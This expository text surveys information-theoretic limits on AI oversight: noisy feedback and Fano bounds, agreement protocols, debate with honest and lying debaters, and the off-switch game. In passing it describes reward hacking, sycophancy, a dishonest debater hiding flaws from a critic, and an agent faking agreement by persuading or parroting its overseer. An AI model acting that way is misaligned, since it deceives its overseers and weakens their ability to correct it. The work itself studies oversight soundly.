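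The overseer may do better to delegate the decision than to ask for a report. In the budget example with b = 1/20, letting the agent take any share up to 0.95 gives the overseer an average loss of 0.0023, compared with 0.0159 for the best three-message report. The overseer has to commit to this rule, because a request for 0.60 reveals that the job needs only 0.55, and it would otherwise cut the share to that amount. Delegation works well here because the agent's aims are close to the overseer's, but it would be dangerous if the overseer had misjudged those aims.

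### Designing for short messages and self-interest together

In *Mechanism Design with Communication Constraints*, Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2012) consider a principal who pays two agents to produce something. Each agent knows its own cost per unit, but the principal and the other agent don't, and the messages are too short to state it exactly. Under standard assumptions about the distribution of costs, the principal can account for incentives by replacing each agent's cost with a higher "virtual" cost, which includes the extra pay needed to keep the agent honest. For example, if costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the principal wants to maximise profit, the virtual cost is twice the real one. The principal can then choose the best protocol as if the agents were honest.

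As with honest agents, a message can convey more if it depends on earlier ones. Mookherjee and Tsumagari find that agents should therefore take turns if the total number of bits is limited. If time is limited instead, they should all send one bit simultaneously in each of many rounds.

If the agents can produce separately, the principal always does better by letting them choose their own output than by setting their output from their messages alone. Their pay then depends on both output and messages. This works better because an agent's choice can reflect details of its cost that did not fit into a message. An overseer could similarly charge an agent for computing time and let it decide how much to use, if the agent responds to the charge.

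## How many bits must pass before an agent knows what its overseer wants?

Even an honest overseer has to convey its wishes through approvals, ratings and corrections. If it might want any of M things, the agent needs log2 M bits to identify which one, by the counting rule. This assumes every bit arrives intact, but people make mistakes when they give feedback.

### Feedback as a noisy channel

A channel turns an input into an output, sometimes with errors. The mutual information between the two is the average number of bits by which the output reduces uncertainty about the input. A channel's capacity is the highest mutual information it allows per use.

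Suppose an overseer compares two answers and marks the wrong one 10% of the time. The capacity is then 1 − h(0.1) = 0.53 bits per comparison, where h(p) = p log2(1/p) + (1 − p) log2(1/(1 − p)) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. Identifying one of 2^20 possible targets (about a million) with near certainty therefore takes at least 38 comparisons, instead of the 20 needed if the overseer made no errors. Replies carry even less information when one answer is much more common than the other. If an overseer approves 97% of an agent's requests, a reply carries at most h(0.03) = 0.19 bits on average, and identifying the same target would take more than 100 replies.

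Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, describes an overseer as two channels in a row. What the overseer wants shapes an internal judgement, and the judgement shapes the signal that the agent sees. Each step can lose information about the overseer's wishes but cannot add any, so the two together carry no more than the narrower one. An approve button limits even a careful overseer to 1 bit per use. If the overseer barely reads the request, a longer feedback form won't help, because there is little in the judgement to write down. Cao expects the judgement to be the narrower channel in most cases. (Cao calculates capacity for given probabilities of the possible targets, whereas Shannon's capacity is the maximum over all such probabilities.)

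### The Fano bound

Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on an agent's error rate when it has too little information. Suppose M targets are equally likely, and the agent receives an average of C bits of information about the right one before it guesses. Its uncertainty falls from log2 M bits to log2 M − C.

Let p be the probability that the guess is wrong. Someone could remove the remaining uncertainty by telling the agent whether it guessed right, which takes at most 1 bit, and naming the right target if it did not, which takes at most log2 M bits. The agent needs the name only a fraction p of the time, so the remaining uncertainty is at most 1 + p log2 M. Rearranging log2 M − C ≤ 1 + p log2 M gives

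p ≥ 1 − (C + 1)/log2 M.

Cao then assigns a loss between 0 and 1 to each possible action. The right action for a target has a loss of at most ε, and an action that fits a different target has a loss of at least ε + Δ. The average loss is therefore at least (ε + Δ)(1 − (C + 1)/log2 M).

With 2^20 possible targets and 5 bits of information, the second factor is 1 − 6/20 = 0.7. If every mistake has a loss of 1 and the right action has a loss of 0, the average loss is at least 0.7. To reduce the average loss to 0.05, the agent needs at least 0.95 × 20 − 1 = 18 bits.

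The true error can be much higher than the bound. An error-free 5-bit message can distinguish only 32 targets, so an agent that receives one would guess right once in 32,768 tries. But a channel can carry the same 5 bits on average by revealing the target completely a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. The agent is then wrong 75% of the time, which is close to the bound.

For some tasks the bound is weak or has no effect. When the agent only has to know whether to run a command, M is 2, and the formula never gives a bound above zero. The bound is also weak when near misses cause little loss. One of Cao's examples is a ranking, where the loss is the share of pairs in the wrong order. Ten suppliers form 45 pairs, and the closest wrong ranking reverses only one of them, so ε + Δ is 1/45 and the bound cannot exceed 2.2%. Considering only a few very different rankings increases the loss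 from each mistake but lowers M. Cao defines the overall limit as the highest bound that any such choice gives.

### Do more labels help?

Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot push the loss below the bound. This is correct if the overseer's targets are unrelated to each other and the overseer responds only once about each. The number of labels doesn't appear in the formula because the theorem gives the agent only one signal about each target. The other labels in Cao's dataset concern other targets, drawn independently. The agent can learn from them how to read the overseer's signals, but the bound holds even for an agent that reads them perfectly.

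Many preferences last longer than that. A firm that wants quiet printers this week will probably want them next week too. If m signals concern the same target and their errors are independent, together they carry at most mC bits, and the minimum error rate becomes 1 − (mC + 1)/log2 M. The table shows this minimum for C = 5 and M = 2^20, next to the actual error rate for a channel that reveals the target a quarter of the time.

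| Signals about the same target | Fano bound on error | Error if each signal reveals the target with probability 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 75% |
| 2 | 45% | 56% |
| 3 | 20% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 32% |
| 10 | 0% | 6% |

The last column shows that a bound of zero doesn't guarantee success, but the error keeps falling as more signals arrive. An overseer who can send error-free 5-bit messages could send the whole target in four messages.

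When every label repeats the same judgement, more labels can correct slips in how the overseer expresses it, but not errors in the judgement itself. If an overseer rejects a command a thousand times because they misunderstand what it does, the agent learns no more about what they want than that one mistaken judgement can reveal. To get the overseer to reconsider, the agent would have to explain the command better or ask a different question. Cao's model excludes this case because it assumes that the overseer forms a new judgement for every label.

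Cao also gives an upper limit on the loss. This limit is mainly the loss measured on m training examples plus a margin of √(K/2m), where K measures how far training moves the model from its starting point. Cao shows that K averages at most mC plus some further terms, where C is the capacity in nats (1 bit is 0.69 nats). If K is that large, the margin is at least √(C/2) however many examples there are. When C exceeds 2.9 bits, the margin is more than 1, the highest possible loss, so capacity alone gives no useful limit on the loss.

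Cao also suggests that if training continues after the model has absorbed all the useful signal, the model may start to fit quirks of the channel, such as an overseer's weakness for flattery. Cao considers this consistent with reports of sycophancy and of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers intended. The theorems allow this explanation but do not show that it is the cause.

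### Why two parties can agree quickly

An agent may not need to identify its overseer's target exactly if the two can agree on how good each plan is. In 1976, Robert Aumann proved a theorem about two people with a common prior, which means that they assigned the same probabilities to everything before they saw different evidence. If both update their beliefs rationally and their current estimates are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the estimates, both know that both know them, and so on. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) infers from this that people with a common prior who disagree ought to be able to reach agreement by exchanging information.

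Suppose an agent and its overseer estimate the chance that a command will do harm. There are six equally likely situations, and the command is harmful in situations 2 and 3. The agent knows whether the situation is one of 1–2, 3–4 or 5–6. The overseer knows whether it is one of 1–3 or 4–6. In situation 1, they could have this exchange:

- The agent gives its estimate as 1/2. This rules out situations 5 and 6, where it would have said 0.
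- The overseer says 2/3, since two of situations 1, 2 and 3 are harmful. This tells the agent that the situation is one of those three.
- The agent says 1/2 again. In situation 3 it would now have been certain of harm, so the overseer can rule that out.
- The overseer, left with situations 1 and 2, also says 1/2.

Neither party describes its evidence, so the agent's second "1/2" is informative only because the overseer can work out what the agent would have said if its evidence had been different.

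In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson proves that such an exchange need not take impractically long when the parties know a great deal, though he describes having expected that it would. If two parties with a common prior take turns announcing their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1, on the order of 1/(δε²) messages are enough for them to agree within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The number does not depend on how much either of them knows.

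The proof uses the fact that a rational agent who has just announced an estimate must expect a rational overseer's reply to equal it on average, because the reply will take account of everything the announcement reveals. Aaronson points out that human conversation is very different. If one person puts the chance of an event at 5% and another answers 90%, the second should expect the first's next estimate to be 90% on average.

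Since b varies around a, the average of b² exceeds the average of a² by the average of (b − a)². While the two estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average square by at least δε². The estimates lie between 0 and 1, so their average square cannot exceed 1, and this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times. That is 1,000 messages for ε = δ = 0.1 and a million for ε = δ = 0.01.

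Sending an exact estimate could take infinitely many bits, but Aaronson shows that 2-bit messages are enough for agreement and that the number of messages needed stays of the same order. Two parties who each hold n bits generally need to exchange on the order of n bits to estimate a random function of their inputs to within 0.1. Agreement takes fewer bits because the parties' estimates only have to be close to each other, not to the true value.

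The exact number of bits is still uncertain. Aaronson found cases in which announcing estimates takes almost 1/ε² bits but a different protocol takes fewer. He could not prove that every protocol needs more than about log(1/ε) bits.

### Agreement without perfect reasoning

Real agents and overseers are not perfectly rational. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) shows that a weaker condition called calibration is enough if the parties interact repeatedly. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. The paper requires calibration to hold separately for each value of the other party's latest estimate.

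In one example, a doctor and a predictive model see different information about each patient. They take turns estimating the patient's outcome until they agree, and later learn the actual outcome. If both are calibrated in this sense, over a long series of patients they agree within ε after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds in all but a fraction δ of cases. This matches Aaronson's result, but neither of them has to reason perfectly. Developers can efficiently convert any existing model into one that meets the calibration condition, but the doctor has to meet it too.

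In another version, each party names the treatment it considers best, so the doctor doesn't have to state probabilities. They stop when each finds the other's choice within ε of its own best option. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, two rational parties with a common prior need at most 3/(2εδ) + 1 messages, however many kinds of outcome the treatment could have. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is at most 151 messages. If there are eight treatments, each message takes 3 bits, for a total of at most 453 bits. An overseer could settle on a plan with an agent in the same way, by naming the plan it prefers in each message.

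### Many agents and many objectives

Aaronson discusses the argument that two people's priors differ only because their lives have differed, so their priors must once have been the same. An AI agent and its overseer have no obvious shared starting point, so *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) drops the assumption of a common prior.

In Nayebi's model, N agents, some of them people, have to agree on M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. (M now counts objectives, not possible targets.) Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of the world. Every agent has its own prior over the states and some private information, and broadcasts messages about the scores it expects. The agents agree when, for every objective and every pair of agents, the pair's expected scores differ by at most ε with probability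 above 1 − δ.

Nayebi states that in some cases any protocol needs Ω(MN² log(1/ε)) bits, which means at least MN² log(1/ε) times a constant that the formula doesn't specify.

Nayebi (2025), an extended version of the paper, bases the bound on an argument about two parties who each know one part of a sum. In a simplified form of the argument, a command's score is the average of two numbers, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the agent knows the first number, which measures how well the command will work, and only the overseer knows the second, which measures how much the result matters. Each party estimates the score by averaging its own number with the value it expects for the other's, given the messages they have exchanged. For a given overseer's number and series of messages, the two estimates are within ε of each other only if the agent's number lies in a certain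 range of width 4ε.

If the agent sends t bits, it can produce at most 2^t different message sequences. The corresponding ranges cover at most a fraction 4ε × 2^t of the agent's possible numbers. To agree with probability 1 − δ, the parties therefore need t ≥ log2((1 − δ)/4ε). For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the agent has to send at least 5 bits, and by the same argument so does the overseer. The two share a prior in this example, so the bound doesn't depend on their having different priors. For M unrelated objectives, the parties have to repeat the exchange M times.

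### How large is the bound?

For an agent and one overseer with 1,000 objectives and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 1,000 × 2² × log2 100, or about 27,000 bits, up to the unknown constant. Sending that many bits would take about 1,600 tokens at 17 bits each, or about 7,200 tokens of ordinary prose. Requiring agreement to within one in a million only triples these numbers.

The Fano bound gives a similar figure. If each of 1,000 objectives can have any of 100 values, identifying one of the 100^1000 possible targets takes 6,644 bits. An overseer who knew the values could list them as 1,000 two-digit numbers. Conveying them through comparisons with a 10% error rate would take at least 12,500 comparisons, so the form of the feedback can matter more than the amount of information in the preference.

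The bound is therefore a serious obstacle only when there are an extremely large number of objectives or agents. Nayebi argues that encoding "all human values" is intractable, and notes that M could be as large as the number of possible states, which can be exponential. With 2^30 objectives, the formula gives about 29 billion bits for two parties. But this assumes that each objective needs its own information, as in the worst case for unrestricted valuations, where knowing the value of one bundle doesn't help to predict the value of another. If 1,000 objectives all follow from ten underlying preferences, the parties only have to communicate those ten preferences.

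Nayebi recommends agreeing on a small set of values, compressing objectives, delegating some decisions, or disclosing preferences progressively instead of specifying everything at the start. Progressive disclosure suits an overseer well because most situations a complete specification would cover never arise.

Nayebi also gives a protocol that reaches agreement in O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)) messages, where O means "at most a constant times". Each message need only be "high", "medium" or "low". The agents exchange expected scores until their beliefs are compatible with some common prior, then adopt that prior and continue as in Aaronson's protocol. It is a strong assumption that they will adopt it, because an overseer may see no reason to give up its own.

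For two parties, 1,000 objectives and ε = δ = 0.01, the second term of the upper bound alone is about 10^19 messages, while the lower bound is 27,000 bits. Nayebi calls the bounds closely matched for some kinds of protocol, but only up to polynomial terms, which are enormous in this example. The number of bits an agent needs in practice could lie almost anywhere between the two bounds.

### What broadcasting changes

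The N² in the lower bound comes from adding up the two-party bound over all pairs of agents. This is justified if each pair has to hold a separate conversation. But agents in Nayebi's model broadcast, so one message can inform all the others at once.

Suppose 100 agents each know one independently drawn number between 0 and 1, and an objective depends on all 100 numbers. If each agent broadcasts its number rounded to two decimals, which takes 7 bits, the group sends 700 bits. Every pair then agrees on the objective's value within 0.01, as long as changing any one number changes the objective by no more than the number itself changed. Averages of the kind used in the two-party proof meet this condition. For the same group, the formula N² log2(1/ε) with ε = 0.01 gives about 66,000 bits.

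Agents can make savings of this kind without broadcasting. One agent can collect all the numbers and send the others a summary, which takes 198 messages for 100 agents instead of one exchange for each of the 4,950 pairs. In Aaronson's result for groups, the number of messages also grows more slowly than N². If N agents with a common prior communicate over a network in which no two are more than d links apart, on the order of Nd²/(δε²) messages bring every pair into agreement. Collina and colleagues find that the number of times each calibrated party has to speak does not depend on the size of the group.

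None of this matters for one agent and one overseer, because there is only one pair. For an agent that serves thousands of people, the total number of bits may grow in proportion to N instead of N² if everyone in the group can read the same messages or rely on someone to summarise them.

### Protocols that change beliefs gradually

Nayebi proves higher bounds for protocols that meet extra conditions. Some of these bounds depend on ν, which measures how far apart the agents' priors are. If a protocol must leave the agents' beliefs no further apart than they started, the bound becomes Ω(MN²(ν + log(1/ε))). This is barely higher than the earlier bound, since ν is at most 1 in this result.

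The bound rises much more, to Ω(MN²(Dν + log(1/ε))), if messages can change beliefs only gradually and the agents must construct a common prior in a particular way before they try to agree. Gradually means that a message of b bits can be at most β^b times as likely in one state of the world as in another, for some fixed β. With one objective, two parties, ν = 0.1 and about a million states (2^20), this formula gives roughly 420,000 bits, while the general formula gives 27.

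Nayebi considers gradual change realistic because agents usually adjust their beliefs in small steps. But the condition rules out many ordinary statements of fact. If an agent writes "the backup exists" only when it does, the message is infinitely more likely in states with a backup than in states without one. An agent that has observed the exact state and is allowed to report it can name it in 20 bits, after which the difference in priors no longer matters. The agents thus need the extra bits because they are restricted to hints, and an overseer can avoid many of them by asking for definite facts that it can check.

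Limited computing power is a separate obstacle. Nayebi estimates that one protocol would take about 10^(10^13) basic steps for two parties with a common prior, one objective and very loose requirements (ε = δ = 1/2). That protocol makes the parties almost indistinguishable from perfect reasoners, which is far more than agreement requires. For example, two parties who both answered 1/2 to everything would agree at once, and the calibrated parties in Collina and colleagues' model need no such calculation.

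Nayebi also argues that reward hacking is inevitable in large state spaces, because agents that learn from random samples will miss rare dangers. In the supporting proof, two parties' priors differ by only a tiny amount ν, and the protocol must draw at least on the order of 1/ν samples, or about a billion for a difference of one in a billion. This limit is on samples rather than bits, and an overseer who already knows about a rare danger can identify one state among a billion in 30 bits. Nayebi therefore advises focusing oversight on the states that matter most for safety instead of covering all of them evenly.

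### Agreeing is not the same as being right

Aaronson states that the theorem does not depend on whether the parties' estimates match reality. Suppose a firm has either old or new printers, and the agent has found a cartridge that fits only one kind. The overseer knows which printers the firm has, the agent knows which printers the cartridge fits, and all combinations are equally likely. Each puts the chance that the cartridge fits the firm's printers at 1/2, so they agree immediately and would learn nothing by repeating their estimates. But if the overseer wrote "old" or "new", the agent would know from that one bit whether the cartridge fits.

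*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* leaves open the question of when an agreed estimate is approximately correct. Collina and colleagues give a partial answer. In their model, the agreed estimates have a lower average squared error than either party's initial estimates, and longer conversations bring larger improvements. The agreed estimates may still be less accurate than the best estimate that the combined evidence would allow. In the printer example, the conversation ends at once, so it brings no improvement. Calibration requires both parties to learn the true outcome afterwards, but an overseer might never learn it if the effects of an agent's work are hard to see.

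An agent can satisfy Nayebi's definition either by learning the overseer's preference or by persuading the overseer to adopt the agent's view. Persuasion is useful when the agent knows more about the facts, such as what a command will delete, but it defeats the purpose when the agent is supposed to find out how much the overseer would mind losing the files. An agent can also produce agreement by repeating whatever the overseer said last, without learning anything that applies to the next case. A better test is to have the agent record its predictions of the overseer's decisions in new cases before the overseer answers.

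## How can an agent inform an overseer who can take in only a little?

An overseer often has less time, memory or technical knowledge than the agent it supervises. Even if they share every goal, the overseer may treat two situations as the same when the agent knows they call for different decisions. The agent can tell the overseer how the situations differ. Alternatively, a second agent can check the first agent's work and show the overseer only the part they disagree about.

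### Supplying the missing distinctions

Suppose an agent and its overseer both watch a printer. The agent can tell five conditions apart: in good order, low on toner, jammed, overheated and broken. The overseer can tell only whether the printer is working (the first two) or has stopped (the other three). To decide as the agent would, the overseer also has to learn which of those two or three conditions the printer is in.

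*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) builds a general model of such gaps, in which each party is a controller with a limited number of memory states. Two series of observations fall into the same class for a party if every controller with that much memory, whatever it did next, would see the same things with the same probabilities after either series. A party with more memory can follow every strategy open to a party with less, so extra memory can split classes but never merge them. Each of the overseer's classes therefore consists of one or more whole classes of the agent's.

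Let |Q_A| be the number of classes the agent can tell apart and |Q_B| the number the overseer can. Suppose all the agent's classes occur equally often, and each of the overseer's classes contains the same number of them, r = |Q_A|/|Q_B|. The overseer already knows its own class, so a message only has to pick out one of r possibilities. By the counting rule, R bits can pick out at most 2^R, so the agent needs at least

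log2 r = log2 |Q_A| − log2 |Q_B|

bits per step. This is the critical rate. With fewer bits, the overseer mistakes one class for another with a probability of at least 1 − 2^R/r, however cleverly the agent writes. If r is 8 and the message has 1 bit, that is 75%.

For the printer, the critical rate is log2 5 − log2 2 = 1.32 bits per step. The rate can be fractional because the agent can encode several steps together. The average number of bits needed is slightly higher because five conditions don't divide evenly into two categories. Picking out one of three conditions takes 1.58 bits and one of two takes 1 bit, which averages 1.35 if all five are equally likely.

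In a larger example, Nixon gives the sender 16 memory states and the receiver only one. The sender can tell apart 781 classes and the receiver 289. The critical rate is log2(781/289) = 1.43 bits, barely more than for the printer, because the rate depends on the ratio of these numbers, not their difference. But one of the receiver's classes contains 43 of the sender's. If events stayed within that class, the sender could need up to 5.4 bits per step. Nixon calls the formula a worst case, but that is correct only if each of the receiver's classes contains the same number of the sender's.

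### Tests in small environments

Nixon tested the model in eight simulated environments, none with more than 257 states. The tests measured a loss that combines how much the two parties' beliefs differ and how much their actions differ. In Tiger, a standard puzzle about which of two doors hides a tiger, the critical rate is 1.05 bits. The loss stayed above 0.3 at lower rates and fell below 0.02 at 3 bits. In RockSample, where an agent moves around inspecting rocks, the sender had 40 classes and the receiver 7, for a critical rate of 2.5 bits, which Nixon rounds up to 3. Crossing the critical rate lowered the loss only from 0.73 to 0.52.

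The 781 classes come from Chain5, an environment with five states and five possible observations. The loss there began to drop sharply near 1.4 bits, but reaching a strict target took many more bits. The table compares the critical rate with the smallest whole number of bits that met the target, for runs of different lengths. It also shows the number of possible observation sequences and how many bits it takes to number them.

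| Steps | Possible series | Bits to number them | Critical rate | Bits needed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 5 | 0.43 | 5 |
| 3 | 156 | 8 | 0.79 | 8 |
| 4 | 781 | 10 | 1.43 | 10 |
| 5 | 3,906 | 12 | 2.29 | 12 |

The third and last columns are identical. The code in these tests assigned messages to the sender's classes without using what the receiver already knew, so the sender apparently had to name the entire series to meet the target. The tests are consistent with the critical rate being a lower limit, but they do not show that a practical code can come close to it.

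The rate can also be much lower than the formula gives, because agents that behave purposefully keep returning to the same few situations and, as with Shannon's entropy, likely situations can have short messages. For Chain5, Nixon calculates that near-optimal behaviour lowers the required rate to 0.08 bits per step, or about one bit every 12 steps. The paper's headline figure of a 19-fold saving compares this rate with the 1.43 bits for evenly visited classes. Random behaviour needs only 0.29 bits, so purposeful behaviour accounts for a factor of 3.6. That factor is rough, because a second estimate for random behaviour gives 0.59 bits.

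### What the model proves about real overseers

Nixon proves that some loss is unavoidable whenever the receiver is regularly in a class that contains more than 2^R of the sender's classes. The proof assumes that both parties draw on the same observations, or that the receiver sees a degraded version of what the sender sees. Nixon also proves that suitable codes can approach the limit, but only if each step's situation is independent of earlier ones and the receiver's actions don't affect what the sender observes. For situations that depend on earlier ones, Nixon offers an argument but acknowledges a gap in it.

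The argument extends from these controllers to people and language models only by analogy. Nobody knows how many classes a language model or a human overseer can tell apart, so the formula can't be used to calculate a number of bits for them. Nixon presents the applications to human feedback and to routing questions between a strong and a weak language model as qualitative. The model also leaves out what the overseer knows that the agent doesn't, including the overseer's preferences.

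The critical rate counts every distinction, including those that make no difference to the decision. An overseer deciding only whether to call a technician may not need to know whether the printer is jammed or overheated. Nixon leaves open how to identify the distinctions that matter. An overseer who only accepts or rejects a piece of work could manage with a single bit of advice, given a reason to trust it.

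### Letting a critic find the mistake

Debate is one way to provide that reason. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, each trained to win. In what follows, the proposer defends a claim and the critic attacks it.

Suppose the proposer reports the total of 2^20 invoices, about a million, and the critic says it is wrong. The proposer has to state a total for each half of the invoices, and the overseer checks that the two add up to the original figure. If they do and that figure is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and the critic names it. The proposer then splits that half, and so on. After 20 splits only one invoice is left, so the overseer does 20 additions and reads one invoice instead of a million. If the proposer is honest, every total it states is correct, so these checks find no error.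 Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers.

They also worked out which problems such a game can settle if the judge is a computer program limited to polynomial time:

- Without help, the judge can settle the problems in the class P, which are those it can solve itself.
- If a proposer may offer a solution for the judge to check, the judge can settle the problems in NP.
- If a critic may answer, the judge can settle whether some proposal survives every possible objection, and each further turn adds another layer of this kind.
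- If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if solving them takes exponential time.

This result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power.

In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues used a neural network as the judge of handwritten digits and let it see only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar debated by revealing three pixels each, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The liar had to name its false digit at the start of these debates. When it could change its answer to suit the pixels, the honest player won 74.4% of the time.

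### Counting the bits a judge reads

The 2018 result did not show how an honest debater with realistic computing power could win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against a liar with unlimited time. The proposer writes out every step of its work, the critic points to one step, and the judge checks that step. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the work.

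The number of human answers the judge needs can be large even if it doesn't grow. If people's answers vary, the judge has to estimate how often they would agree with the disputed step. With the constants in the published protocol, this takes about 20 million answers, even when small shifts in people's judgements have little effect on the result. The proposer must also write out an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time.

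*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits a judge must inspect. It describes a calculation as a circuit of s gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The proposer writes down the output of every gate. The critic gives the number of one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs, which takes log2 s bits. The judge reads that number, the gate's output and its two inputs, a total of log2 s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a million gates.

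No method can do much better if the answer depends on all n bits of the input. Suppose a judge reads one bit at a time and chooses each position based on the bits already read. There is one possible first position, at most two second positions, at most four third positions, and so on, for a total of at most 2^ℓ − 1 positions after ℓ steps. All n input bits must be among them, so the judge must read at least log2 n bits, or 20 for a million-bit input. Choosing positions at random could save at most about three bits.

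The method also covers problems in PSPACE. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate of polynomial length. The proposer then writes out every step of the calculation the judge would use to reach a verdict, and the critic points to an error in it, so the judge doesn't have to work through its own reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is, but their theorem allows any fixed multiple of log n. If reaching a verdict on that input takes n³ gates, the judge reads 63 bits.

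These counts cover only what the judge reads. The debaters may have to write millions of bits, and the critic has to know where the mistake is.

### When the critic cannot find the mistake

A dishonest proposer can exploit the critic's limits. Suppose it claims that a number is prime when the number is actually the product of two very large primes. It divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime, so they know that one of these claims is false. But finding out which one would mean factoring the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time, so the critic can only guess. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it arose in debate experiments.

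In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues have the critic estimate the probability that each claim is false, so it no longer has to find the false one. The proposer is rewarded only if it shows that one of these estimates is too high or too low. Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which. The critic gives each a 10% chance of being false. The proposer will probably pick a true claim, where the critic's estimate is off by only 0.1. If it hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01, so the proposer gets almost no reward for obfuscation.

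The critic's computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims per round. For ten claims, this factor is about a billion, so each round can contain only a few claims. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined a stable argument, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. The paper measures stability with a number ρ. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. An honest proposer can win only with a stable argument whose parts it can assess correctly, so the method rejects true claims that have no such argument.

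*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same problems. Suppose the proposer says that most papers in a field, two thirds of them, support a claim. If most are actually against it, the proposer must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting it. A critic who picks a paper at random from the supposed two thirds therefore has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding a misdescribed one, without knowing beforehand which those are. Here ρ is 4.

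If the proposer instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one misdescribed paper is enough to reverse the result, and ρ is 50. The critic may then object that the argument is too sensitive, and the proposer loses.

If the argument has d levels of nested parts, one run catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that bound is 1 in 64, so 191 runs are enough to catch a lie 95% of the time. With 99 parts at each level, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 claims. Honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides, and the guarantee holds for each individual question.

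Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can find a flaw with far fewer than ρ^d questions if it can learn about human judgement only by asking. The much smaller logarithmic counts assume the critic has already located the flaw. But a critic that can predict the overseer's answers could answer most of the questions itself and show the overseer only the flaw.

This limit matters for safety claims, which are often true only if every part is true. If an agent says that a command is safe because each of the 200 files it deletes is temporary, one exception makes the claim false, so ρ is 200. Repeatedly halving the list lowers ρ to 2 but adds eight levels, and 2^8 is 256. A critic that can't tell which files matter would have to check nearly all of them.

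### What the judge has to get right

All these protocols need a judge who answers the last, small question correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a dispute over a large code change that comes down to which version of a library is in use. An overseer can look that up without understanding the rest of the code. Other disputes may end in a question that needs expertise or taste. The 2023 paper leaves open whether debate still works if the judge is wrong about some questions.

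People also tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe (belief bias). Irving and colleagues add that a judge must let one refuted point decide the debate, even if another of the loser's points sounded convincing. They suggest training judges or taking a majority vote among several. Experiments with language models as debaters and judges have shown some gains in accuracy, but the theorems treat human judgement as the final standard and do not correct its errors.

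### Can debate reveal a preference?

Debate can help overseers work out their own preferences. In an example by Irving and colleagues, one agent recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The judge likes Bali until the first agent says that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The agents still learn at most one bit about what the judge wants from the verdict, but the judge no longer bases it on a mistake about passports.

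Finding out what an agent prefers is harder. Irving and colleagues note that debate works only if the debaters cannot fake the evidence they reveal. Two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. An agent's statement about its own preferences, or a counterparty's statement of its valuation, is like a report on a hidden coin. The critic may not know the truth, and even if it does, it may have no evidence to show the judge.

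An agent's behaviour leaves evidence that an overseer can check. If a critic says that a purchasing agent chose the more expensive supplier in 40 of 50 orders, the overseer can settle a dispute about any order by looking at one invoice. But this pattern could come from an agent that cares about quality or from one that favours a particular supplier. To tell these apart, the overseer needs orders in which the favoured supplier offers the worse product.

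## Does a wider channel make an agent defer more to its overseer?

An overseer's decision matters only if the agent waits for it. Letting an agent explain more can help the overseer make a better decision, and in some cases the agent then defers more. In other cases, one additional message makes the agent stop asking almost entirely.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models an agent that is considering an action, such as running a command. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the overseer, who then either allows the action or switches the agent off. The agent wants whatever is best for the overseer, but only the overseer knows what the action is worth.

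Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting at once and switching off both yield 0 on average. If the agent waits, the overseer allows the action only when it is worth +10, which yields 5 on average. The agent therefore does best by deferring.

This result assumes the overseer knows everything the agent knows, but a person supervising a programming agent often doesn't know what a command will do.

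### An agent that is right not to ask

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the agent and the overseer each see only part of the situation. They still receive the same payoff, and each knows the other's strategy.

In the main example, an overseer wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the overseer knows which. The agent has a program for the job, and only the agent knows whether it is legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the payoff from running the program in each case. Not running it yields 0.

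| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

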